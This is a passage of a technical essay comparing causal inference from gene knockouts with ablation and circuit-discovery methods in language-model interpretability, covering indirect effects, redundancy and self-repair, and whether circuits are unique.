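For the example with c = 0.3, with a column for each perturbed gene and a row for each measured gene, in the order A, B, C:

T = [ 1, 0, 0 ; 0.8, 1, 0 ; 0.7, 0.5, 1 ]

T⁻¹ = [ 1, 0, 0 ; −0.8, 1, 0 ; −0.3, −0.5, 1 ]

The direct effects 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 appear in the inverse with their signs reversed. With c = 0, the −0.3 would be 0.

Modular response analysis (MRA), which dates from 2002, applies this idea to cells. Borg, Colinge and Ravel (2023), in *Modular response analysis reformulated as a multilinear regression problem*, write it as:

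r = −[diag(R⁻¹)]⁻¹ R⁻¹

R holds the proportional change in every gene after each perturbation, and r holds the direct effects, with −1 on the diagonal by convention. Dividing by diag(R⁻¹), which keeps only the diagonal of the inverse, cancels the strength of each perturbation, so the experimenter does not need to know it. MRA also allows feedback loops, provided the cell has settled into a steady state.

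*Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* (Lorch, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for gene expression that fluctuates randomly over time. If regulation is linear, perturbing every gene is enough to determine all the direct effects, provided we know both the initial push that each perturbation gives to every gene and the final change in expression. Screens usually measure only the final change, so Lorch and colleagues calculate the initial push from a model trained on the data. In real cells, the result therefore depends on that model's accuracy.

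### Why inversion is hard in real cells

MRA requires a perturbation of every gene, proportional responses and accurate measurements. Real screens can fall short on all of these.

If responses are not proportional, MRA can report an edge that doesn't exist. Suppose A has no direct edge to C, and C stays at 0 until B reaches 0.4, then equals B − 0.4. If A is 1, then B is 0.8 and C is 0.4. Removing A lowers B by 0.8 and C by 0.4. Halving B lowers both B and C by 0.4, which suggests that C changes one for one with B. Removing A should then lower C by 0.8 through B, twice the measured drop. To make up the difference, MRA would report a direct edge of −0.4 from A to C, with A repressing C.

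Borg and colleagues found false edges of this kind in a simulated network of six signalling molecules. Changing each molecule's activity by 50% gave non-zero values for edges that did not exist, even without noise. Smaller perturbations keep the response closer to a straight line, but when Borg and colleagues added noise, the smallest perturbations gave the largest errors. The experimenter has to compromise on size, and in a strongly non-linear system there may be no perturbation small enough to keep the response nearly straight and large enough to outweigh the noise.

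On the 100-gene DREAM4 networks, standard MRA was little better than guessing. Borg and colleagues improved it by treating the equations as a regression, which can use repeated measurements and drop weak edges. Their best version would have ranked first among the original DREAM4 entries on these networks. They also report good results on simulated networks of up to 1,000 genes, but they generated those data from MRA's linear equations and then added noise, so these larger tests don't show how accurate the method is when responses are non-linear.

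Noise can also make the matrix of total effects impossible to invert, or make its inverse very inaccurate. In *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on the regulatory network*, Brown, Morris and colleagues (2023) therefore look for a matrix close to the measured one whose inverse has few non-zero entries. They applied this method, inspre, to 788 genes in the K562 screen by Replogle and colleagues. They found 131,155 significant total effects, covering about 21% of ordered gene pairs, and inspre accounted for them with only 10,423 direct edges. The shortest path between two genes typically explained only about 11% of the total effect, which suggests that most effects travel along many routes.

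The number of direct edges is only a rough estimate, because it depends on how heavily the method penalises extra edges and on the cut-off for calling an edge zero. Brown and colleagues also used an approximate ban on loops to make the calculation more stable, although K562 cells probably do have feedback. Because inspre needs a perturbation of every gene it includes, they had to omit thousands of genes. Any effect that passes only through omitted genes counts as direct.

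### Incomplete screens and noisy middle genes

Suppose an experimenter perturbs only A in the example with c = 0.3. However strong the perturbation, B is always 0.8 times A and C is always 0.7 times A. The true equation, C = 0.5B + 0.3A, fits these data perfectly, but so does C = 0.875B, which has no direct edge from A to C. Repeating the experiment can't distinguish the two equations, but perturbing B separately can, because B then no longer moves in step with A.

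In *Experimental noise cutoff boosts inferability of transcriptional networks in large-scale gene-deletion studies*, Blum, Heramvand and colleagues (2018) calculated how many edges an experimenter could determine when only some genes can be perturbed. They assumed linear responses, no noise and as many experiments as needed. Networks in which a few hubs regulate many other genes were the hardest to infer. If a hub has an unperturbed target, the activity of the hub and the target's other measured regulators can completely determine the target's activity. The experimenter then can't tell from the data whether a third gene responds to the hub or to the target.

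In their analysis, an edge from a hub can be determined only if the experimenter also perturbs all of the hub's other targets. For a hub with ten targets in a screen that perturbs half of all genes at random, the chance of this is 1 in 512. Genes with many incoming edges are much less of a problem. *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on gene network structure* (Brown, Tokolyi and colleagues, 2025) describes the K562 network as scale-free, meaning that a few genes have far more connections than the rest, so this network may well have the harder structure.

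Noise remains a problem even when every gene is perturbed. Blum and colleagues show that a badly measured middle gene can create a false direct edge. Suppose A has no direct effect on C (c = 0), and separate perturbations of A and B give each gene a variance of 1 and the pair a correlation of 0.8. If measurement noise adds a variance of 0.25 to B, a regression of C on A and the measured B gives about 0.16 for A→C and 0.30 for B→C. The correct values are 0 and 0.5. The noisy measurement of B doesn't account for all of A's influence on C, so the regression assigns the remainder to a direct edge. More perturbations of the same quality would make these estimates more precise without correcting them, but averaging repeated measurements would reduce the error.

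Blum and colleagues developed a method that corrects for this bias. They also discard genes whose response to a knockout cannot be distinguished from the ordinary variation between samples, a step that also greatly improved the Lasso. But no method can make up for perturbations that were never made. The yeast data they used covered 1,441 knockouts and 6,170 measured genes, and they estimate that they recovered less than 10% of the direct interactions.

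### What natural variation can add

Natural variation between cells provides information that average knockout effects don't. In the example, suppose each gene also varies a little independently of the others. Among cells with the same level of B, A and C are unrelated if c = 0 but still related if c = 0.3. This shows whether A and C are directly linked, but not always which way the links point. The chains A→B→C and C→B→A produce the same pattern, as does a network in which B regulates both A and C. Statisticians call a set of networks like these a Markov equivalence class.

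Knockouts split these groups into the interventional equivalence classes that GIES searches. Here, knocking out B would be enough to identify either wiring. If C changes and A does not, the links must run from A to B and from B to C, and any link between A and C must run from A to C to avoid a loop. But this holds only if the network has no loops, hidden regulators or exact cancellations, and if B is measured accurately. If the measurements of B are noisy, A and C will seem related even when c = 0.

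### Scoring only what the data can determine

To apply their proposed scoring, Siegenthaler and Gunawan used the transitive closure and reduction to identify the edges in the DREAM4 networks that single knockouts can't determine. On average, yes/no results from single knockouts could not confirm 71.2% of the real edges in the 100-gene networks. Siegenthaler and Gunawan then rescored the contest, ignoring every undetermined edge.

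The same teams came first and last, but many others moved. On the 10-gene networks, the team in sixth place rose to second, while the teams in seventh and ninth fell to 20th and 25th. The ranking for the 100-gene networks changed much less. The knockouts could not rule out about 60% of the better methods' false edges, compared with about 20% for the weaker methods.

But this score excludes many of the cases where a method has to tell a direct effect from an indirect one. In the worked example, it would exclude A→C, so a method that correctly used the difference between 0.4 and 0.7 would get no credit. Siegenthaler and Gunawan acknowledge that their estimate is pessimistic, since it also leaves out the contest's time series. The success of the regression version of MRA on the same networks suggests that effect sizes contain useful information. It therefore makes sense to report this score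 alongside the usual one, which measures how much of the wiring a method recovered.

### Does the ambiguity return in neural networks?

The gene papers do not discuss neural networks, but their definitions apply to them directly. If A, B and C are components of a model, a researcher can change A's output while giving C the value that B had in the normal run. C then changes by exactly A's direct effect on it, as in the path patching of Wang and colleagues. This works even with hundreds of components between A and C, because the researcher can hold them all at their normal values in the same run. A biologist would have to delete a gene on every indirect path.

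The result is exact, but only for particular inputs and replacement values. Suppose C = 0.5B + 0.3AB, so B controls how strongly C responds to A. The direct effect of a one-unit change in A is 0.3 with B held at 1, and zero with B held at 0. Attention heads multiply signals in a similar way, so a direct effect measured on one prompt may not hold on another.

The ambiguity returns if a researcher ablates whole components one at a time and records only which others change. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of attention heads in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. If ablating any head detectably changed every head in later layers, the transitive reduction of a graph with only heads as nodes would keep the 1,584 edges between neighbouring layers. The other 7,920 edges would be uncertain, because a path through the layers in between could explain each effect. This uncertainty would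 come from the choice of experiment, and the researcher could remove it by freezing the heads in between.

Ablating a whole component also removes all its signals together, though they may have different roles. Head A might write one piece of information that component B uses and another that component C uses. Patching the edge from A to C shows that C depends on something A wrote, but not which part. This is one reason to use learned features as nodes instead of whole components.

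Sparse autoencoder features create a problem similar to that of the noisy middle gene, because the autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations only approximately. Suppose c = 0 and the feature for B captures only three-quarters of B. When A rises by one unit, the feature rises by 0.6 and the part of B that the autoencoder missed rises by 0.2. If the researcher holds the feature fixed, the missed part still raises C by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. This looks like a direct edge from A to C, although none exists.

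MRA has a related requirement. According to *Mapping connections in signaling networks with ambiguous modularity*, it works on groups of molecules only if each group affects the others solely through its measured output. The part of the activation that an autoencoder misses is an unmeasured output, so it can violate this requirement.

Unlike measurement noise in a cell, the missed part can be calculated exactly, by subtracting the reconstruction from the real activation. A researcher can then freeze it along with the feature, and the false edge disappears. Comparing the runs with and without the missed part frozen shows how much of A's effect passes through it. The comparison does not show what the missed part represents, so the researcher may know that an effect is indirect but be unable to name the step in between.

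The part that the autoencoder misses is especially important when the features describe the residual stream. Everything layer 0 passes to layer 17 goes through the stream at layer 5, so freezing the whole stream there, at every position in the text, would block any effect. If an effect survives when a researcher freezes only the layer 5 features, it must be passing through what the autoencoder missed, and it would be a mistake to draw it as a direct edge from layer 0 to layer 17.

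## What does a single knockout miss when parts can replace one another?

Suppose C is on whenever A or B is on, and A and B are both normally on. Removing either one leaves C on because the other is still there, so C switches off only if both are removed. A method that scores each part by knocking it out alone gives both A and B zero, the same as a part with no connection to C. This arrangement, called an OR gate, is an extreme case of the fan-in problem from DREAM3, where a gene's other regulators hid the loss of one.

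The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit within a group, handles this case better. To compute it, you remove the parts in every possible order and average the change caused by removing each part. Removing A first leaves C on, a change of 0, while removing A after B switches C off, a change of 1. A's average is therefore ½, and so is B's.

The table compares the OR gate with an AND gate, where C needs both A and B, and with a simple sum, where A and B contribute ½ each:

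| Rule for C | Fall without A | Fall without B | Fall without both | Shapley value of each | Rise if both are off and A returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Sum | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value is the same in every row, so it shows how much A and B matter but not how they combine. Comparing the effect of the double knockout with the two single-knockout effects added together distinguishes the cases. In an OR gate the double knockout has the larger effect, in an AND gate it has the smaller effect, and in a sum the two are equal.

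### Double knockouts in yeast

Cells have a lot of redundancy. A gene may have a near-copy left over from an ancient duplication, or two pathways may do the same job. Yeast can survive losing any one of more than 80% of its genes, according to *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models*. Some of these genes may matter only outside laboratory conditions, but many have a substitute. Geneticists call two genes synthetic lethal if a cell survives losing either one but not both.

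To find such pairs, researchers use an automated system that crosses yeast strains to produce double mutants. As *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast* describes, they grow each mutant as a colony and compare its size with what the single mutants would predict. The usual prediction multiplies the two single results:

ε = f_AB − f_A · f_B

Here f is a mutant's growth as a fraction of normal growth. If each single mutant grows at 90% of the normal rate, the double mutant should grow at 81%. If it grows at 30% instead, ε is −0.51, a strong negative interaction.

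*Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering* describes an early screen that crossed 132 genes with about 4,700 viable deletion strains, and a later one that covered 5.4 million pairs. The early screen found nearly 4,000 pairs, less than 1% of those tested, whose joint loss made the cells sick or killed them. By 2016, the same line of work had tested about 23 million pairs spanning nearly all yeast genes, as *mSphere of Influence* recounts. The resulting map contains about 550,000 negative interactions, according to *Humanized yeast genetic interaction mapping predicts synthetic lethal interactions of FBXW7*, or roughly one for every 40 pairs.

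A negative interaction doesn't prove that two genes are substitutes. The genes with the most interactions in the 2016 map tend to be essential ones, which by definition have no full substitute. Researchers can only weaken these genes, and a cell with one weakened process may not tolerate a second fault elsewhere. The result also depends on what is measured. Another group deleted yeast signalling genes singly and in combination, then measured the expression of other genes. The most common result was "mixed epistasis", in which different sets of genes responded differently to the same double deletion. Two genes can therefore be interchangeable for some purposes but not others.

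### Compensation that the mutation itself triggers

In the OR gate, B was already active before the knockout. A cell can also react to a mutation by changing the expression of related genes, which biologists call genetic compensation or transcriptional adaptation. Zebrafish with a mutation in the gene *egfl7* have no obvious defects, but blocking the gene's RNA causes severely malformed blood vessels. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* reports that related genes are more active in the mutants but not in the fish with blocked RNA.

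This suggests that something other than the loss of the protein triggers the response. Many mutations put a premature stop signal in a gene's RNA, and the cell detects and destroys the faulty RNA. A 2017 review, *Genetic compensation*, describes two zebrafish mutations in the same gene. The mutation whose RNA the cell destroyed more actively had milder effects, which worsened when researchers suppressed the destruction. For another zebrafish gene, the response required the breakdown of the faulty RNA and didn't depend on the level of the protein (*Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay*).

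Two ways of disabling the same gene can therefore give different results. *Transcriptional adaptation in Caenorhabditis elegans* found that worms with any of three premature stop signals in the gene *unc-89* looked normal and had higher expression of a related gene, while worms that lacked the start of *unc-89* grew poorly and had sterile offspring. This change in related genes doesn't always help. *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation by exon-junction complex proteins Y14/RNP-4 and MAGOH/MAG-1* found that related worm genes could become more or less active, depending on the mutation.

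A knockout with no observed effect therefore has at least two possible explanations. Another gene may already have been doing the same job, or the mutation may have triggered a change that compensated for the loss. Disabling the gene by a second method can help tell these apart.

### Backup heads and the hydra effect

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-2 small. When they ablated all three of the main name-mover heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. They looked for the heads with the largest direct effect on the output after the ablation, and called the top eight backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these behaved much like ordinary name movers, while the others behaved differently, for example by attending equally to both names. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts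 of a network during training.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't fully explain it. The researchers ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. After they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

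The change in the MLPs shows that a model can compensate for a removed component without another component taking over its job. Suppose one component adds 1 to the score for a word, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first component also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, knocked out single attention heads on ordinary text. They found self-repair in many later layers across several model families, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They also found that the IOI "backup" heads move names in other kinds of text, so these heads do more than fill in for missing ones.

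Some of the repair came from normalisation. A transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before reading it. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. This effect is perhaps the closest parallel to the response to faulty RNA, although researchers in neither field have drawn it. In both cases, the way the experimenter removes a part can cause compensation that has little to do with the part's function.

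### Does a backup switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent backups don't switch on at all. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect. They then varied the signal in those neurons gradually and measured the contribution E of later units to the right answer:

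E(λ) = own + γλ

At λ = 1 the main neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it carries no information about the answer, and at λ = −1 it has the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer. Suppose a later unit has own = 0 and γ = −2. Its contribution is normally −2, which counts against the right answer, and it rises to 0 when the main neuron's signal is removed. An ordinary ablation would show only the rise of 2, which looks like a backup starting to help.

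Of the 81 later units that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. One limit of the method is that Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose weights were visibly linked to words about truth or falsehood, and another is that their main evidence comes from one task. On IOI, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all with negative slopes.

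Their formula also shows why ablations can be hard to compare. If the main neuron's value is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner, setting it to zero corresponds to λ = −2 for the true statement, which goes further than swapping in the opposite signal. For the false statement, setting it to zero corresponds to λ = 2, which strengthens the correct signal instead of removing it.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name movers in the IOI circuit, and the backups' direct contribution roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution grew gradually as they removed more of the name movers, which fits a graded response better than a switch. When they also froze the backups at their normal outputs, performance fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response was supporting the behaviour. Removing the name movers and backups together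 did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, as in a partial OR gate.

### Redundancy inside a single attention head

An OR gate can also exist within one head. A head gives each position in the text a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the values at those positions. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0. If a researcher removes the first score, softmax moves its weight to the second position, and the output is still 1. Removing both scores changes the output to 0.

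Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, show that gradients miss this too. The slope of the model's output z with respect to score a_j is:

∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_{k≠j} s_k (g_j − g_k)

Here s is a position's weight and g is the effect of changing that weight directly. If the positions with large weights all have the same g, the differences are zero and the slope is close to zero. Attribution patching will then underrate every component that helped to set those scores.

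Their method, GIM, changes the gradient calculation but not the model's forward pass. It recomputes softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more even. For example, doubling the temperature turns weights of about 49.5%, 49.5% and 1% into 47%, 47% and 6%. The third position then counts for more, so the slope is no longer close to zero. GIM also holds the normalisation factor fixed, which removes the kind of repair that Rushing and Nanda found.

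A third change corrects the opposite error, an overestimate. If an input of 3 feeds two factors, 3 × 4 = 12 and 3 × 5 = 15, their product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes all 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the input's effect once through each factor. GIM divides the estimate by two.

On a public benchmark for finding circuits, GIM averaged 2.13 on one measure of faithfulness, compared with 1.56 for the best version of EAP-IG. On a second measure, which ignores whether a component helps or hurts, the two scored about the same. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that GIM assumes all the interacting scores change together, which won't be true of every intervention. Its advantage is that it saves compute by not needing a separate run for each combination.

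### What it costs to test combinations

Testing combinations directly quickly becomes impractical:

| Experiment | Runs for 100 parts | Runs for GPT-2 small's 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each part | 100 | 144 |
| Remove each part, then restore each part alone | 200 | 288 |
| Remove every pair | 4,950 | 10,296 |
| Remove every group of three | 161,700 | 487,344 |
| Estimate Shapley values from 1,000 random orders | About 100,000 | About 144,000 |
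| Test every possible subset | About 10³⁰ | About 10⁴³ |

These figures are for one prompt. Testing every pair of heads is feasible in a small model, but GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which form about 528 million pairs. Testing pairs can also miss redundancy among three or more parts. If any one of A, B and D can keep C on, knocking out any two of them leaves C unchanged.

Removing a whole group takes only one run, but researchers have to choose the group first. Wang and colleagues could remove almost any single MLP layer from GPT-2 small without much harm to the IOI task, but removing every MLP after the first made the model fail. This shows that the later MLPs matter together, but not which of them can replace one another.

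Wang and colleagues faced the same problem when they tested whether their circuit was complete. They required the circuit and the full model to behave alike when any subset of the circuit was removed from both. Its 26 heads alone form about 67 million subsets. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced only small differences, but a search for the worst cases found subsets where the difference was as large as 87% of the full model's original score.

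Gong and colleagues need fewer runs because they start from a known group of heads. They measure the effect of removing each remaining head, with and without the group present, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the group is gone. In the OR gate, removing B has an effect of 0 while A is present and 1 once A is gone. Removing an irrelevant part has an effect of 0 in both cases. The method takes 284 evaluations for the 141 heads other than the main name movers.

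The method recovered the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the method was not just detecting heads that matter in any damaged model. The evidence beyond the known backups is weaker. In 12 further tests, the ranking agreed with measured repair 11 times, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

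Shapley values don't require knowing in advance which parts can replace one another, and we can approximate them by sampling random orders in which to remove parts. *Neuron Shapley* (2020), which Gong and colleagues discuss, applies this idea to neurons. But averaging over orders gives weight to states in which most of the network is missing, and the resulting values still can't distinguish an OR gate from an AND gate.

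A researcher can distinguish AND gates from OR gates by also running the experiment in reverse, starting with every part ablated and restoring one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that removing one part from the normal model finds all the inputs to an AND gate but misses some or all of the inputs to an OR gate, while restoration does the opposite. Both find the inputs to a sum. An algorithm like ACDC, which deletes edges one at a time, usually keeps one input to an OR gate, and which one depends on the order of the search, because the last input becomes essential once the others are gone.

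Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore run both removal and restoration and compare the resulting circuits. Edges found only by removal belong to AND gates, those found only by restoration belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to sums. On the IOI task, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function. Removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing ordinary ones of the same size, which suggests that the combined circuits contained more of the redundant parts. However, an edge's label depends on how large the researcher makes each circuit, and the combined circuits were no more faithful than ordinary ones.

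Testing in both directions can still fail. Suppose C is on if at least two of A, B and D are on. When all three are on, removing any one leaves C on. When all three are off, restoring any one leaves C off. Both tests therefore give all three parts a score of zero. Only an experiment that removes or restores two parts at once would reveal them.

### How closely the two cases match

Redundancy follows the same logic in genes and neural networks, and the number of experiments grows in the same way. The main difference is that a cell can change its gene expression over hours or days after a knockout, while a neural network with fixed weights can compensate only within the same forward pass. Reversing the ablation and rerunning the prompt restores the original behaviour exactly.

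Researchers measure a direct effect by freezing later components at their normal values, but this also blocks this compensation. They can instead freeze only the normalisation factor. When Gong and colleagues did this, their AUROC for the known backups rose from 0.941 to 0.983, so rescaling had been making the backups harder to detect rather than creating them.

In the OR gate, freezing shows that B isn't needed while A is working, but not what B would do if A failed. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know about B, because they may have to remove both A and B. If they then keep training the model, it becomes more comparable to a cell, because its weights can change and new compensation can develop. The ablation studies above kept the weights fixed, so they don't show how much compensation further training would add.

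In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues report several separate circuits that can each do the whole task in the intact model. This is also different from redundancy within one circuit.

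## If the wiring of a neural network is known, is its circuit unique?

Suppose a model chooses the right name whenever its score is above 6, and four edges add 5, 4, 3 and 2 to the score, so the full model scores 14. On their own, the edges that add 5 and 2 give a score of 7, and so do the edges that add 4 and 3. Both pairs give the right answer, and they have no edge in common. We already know every edge and its exact effect, so we can't find out which pair is "the" circuit by measuring more.

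The definition of a circuit in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, doesn't require a circuit to be unique. Circuit researchers usually add requirements for size and faithfulness, but both pairs in the example still qualify as circuits.

A single subgraph can also have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we set the cut-off at 1.5. The rest of the network sometimes, but not always, rules out one of these readings.

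### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations of networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

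To find circuits, they ran every subgraph by itself, with all other neurons and connections removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit by listing the logic gates that could describe each neuron and keeping only the combinations that were consistent from layer to layer. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. There are many interpretations by either count, but a diagram in the same paper shows only 25, so the exact number is unclear.

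They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could implement it. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the algorithm and the network gave the same output. They tried two of the 56 XOR algorithms they had listed. Both fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

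As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the search skipped subgraphs that kept most of the network. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

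Choosing the smallest circuit may not leave just one, since several can tie for smallest. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Their networks had only two inputs, so a candidate circuit had few cases to get right. A language task has many more cases, which should rule out more candidates, but a language model also has vastly more subgraphs that could be candidates.

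### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They first ran DiscoGP, which trains masks and sets every removed edge to zero. They then ran it again with a penalty for reusing the edges it had already found:

L_overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ_{e in R} σ(l_e)

Here E is the set of all edges, R is the set of edges in the earlier circuit, and σ(l_e) is roughly the probability that the new circuit keeps edge *e*. The new circuit can still include an old edge if the benefit outweighs the penalty.

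On the IOI task, this produced two circuits that both chose the right name every time:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy with every other edge at zero | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues found similarly low overlaps, from 5.1% to 11.0%, on eight other tasks and variants, with accuracies of at least 91%.

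The penalty explains some but not all of this difference. When Chen and colleagues changed only the random starting point, two IOI circuits overlapped by 18.5%. Across 20 such runs, 6,560 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 20 appeared in every circuit. With the penalty, 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits.

Those 11 edges might be an essential core to which each run adds optional edges. Chen and colleagues therefore searched within them and found a chain of three edges that achieves 86.7% accuracy alone. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to one attention head in layer 10, then to the output. When they removed any one of these edges from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. Removing one edge already breaks the chain, so the damage from removing a second must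 involve other parts of the model.

When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges from the search, DiscoGP could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task. It could still find one for each of the two sentence patterns separately, so they conclude that no edge is indispensable. But each pattern is an easier task, because the right name always comes first in one and second in the other. A circuit could therefore succeed by using the name's position, without detecting which name occurs twice.

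### What the theorem proves

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for why a task should have several circuits. They treat each edge as adding a fixed amount to the model's output scores, as in the example at the start of this section. A model with E edges has "E choose s" possible circuits of *s* edges. Suppose that we ignore differences in score smaller than δ, that no edge can change a score by more than B, and that a circuit has to match D scores across all the prompts. The number of outcomes we can tell apart is then at most:

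K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

If there are more circuits than outcomes, at least two circuits must produce the same outcome to within δ. If there are many more, some of the matching circuits must also have few edges in common. A small change in the scores doesn't alter the model's answer if the top answer leads by more than twice that change.

The theorem relies on three assumptions. The edges' contributions must be additive, which means ignoring normalisation. Their effects must be close to linear, although removing 96% of a model's edges is a large change. Removing everything outside the circuit must shift each score by less than half the top answer's lead.

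The last assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. The counting argument shows that two circuits agree with each other, but not that either agrees with the full model. In the opening example, the edge that adds 5 has the same score as the pair of edges that add 3 and 2, and both choices give the wrong answer.

The counting argument also weakens as the number of prompts grows. The proof counts each head or MLP as one edge, so GPT-2 small has 156. Even if only ten levels of each score could be distinguished, possible outcomes would outnumber circuits once D passed 45. The more detailed graph in the experiments has far more subgraphs, which raises the limit to about 2,000 scores for circuits the size of A. The theorem is therefore a plausible explanation for the alternative circuits, but the evidence that they exist comes from the experiments.

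### Confidence and alternative groups of neurons

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied groups of neurons that can change a model's answer. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, but the model first has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz set 12 neurons to the values they take when the question is only who the main character is. This often made the model prefer "Simba".

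Yavuz tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 10 or 11 questions each. Patching the 12 chosen neurons reversed the model's preference in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested every subset. The whole group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each reverse the preference.

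These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer's score led by less than 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by 4 or more. Arithmetic could explain this. If each of the 12 neurons can reduce the lead by 1, any three can reverse a lead of 2, so the 12 can be split into four separate groups that each reverse it. Reversing a lead of 7 takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must share at least four. However, Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing results from one model, and the questions differed in more than confidence.

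In Chen and colleagues' theorem, confidence has the opposite effect. A larger lead lets a circuit differ more from the full model without changing the answer, so more circuits can preserve it. When the model is confident, researchers may therefore find the most alternatives if they look for parts that sustain a behaviour, and the fewest if they look for parts that disrupt it. Yavuz's groups also aren't circuits in the usual sense, because neurons that can change an answer can't necessarily produce it by themselves.

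The groups were fairly specific to their questions. The same neurons had similar effects when Yavuz reworded a question, but much weaker effects on other questions.

### Does the model use the circuits that the masks find?

Masking edges can leave a subgraph that works by itself but has little effect in the full model. Suppose three edges add 5, 4 and −4 to the score, and any positive score gives the right answer. The second edge gives the right answer by itself, but in the full model the third edge always cancels it. A search that can delete the third edge can therefore return the second as a circuit.

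The three-edge chain in GPT-2 may be a case of this. It passes through head 7 in layer 10, which Wang and colleagues classed as a "negative name mover". In the full model, this head attends to the right name and lowers its score. The chain supplies only the head's value input, so nothing directs the head's attention, and it spreads evenly over the sentence. The head should then lower the repeated name's score twice and the right name's score once, which leaves the right name ahead. If so, the chain solves the task with a head that normally lowers the right name's score. This explanation combines the findings of the two papers, and neither tests it.

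Circuits A and B raise a similar doubt. Removing A leaves 93% of B's edges in place, yet the model does no better than chance. We might expect B to keep working if it were an independent route to the answer. It may depend on the few edges it shares with A, or it may work only when the rest of the model is switched off. Chen and colleagues describe the circuits as active during normal operation, but they tested each one with every other edge set to zero.

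A stricter goal also makes the circuits more alike. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with two goals. When a circuit only had to predict the right name, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When it had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34%. They suggest that the stricter goal forces circuits to keep edges that are irrelevant to the task. It may also exclude circuits that reach the right answer in a way the model doesn't.

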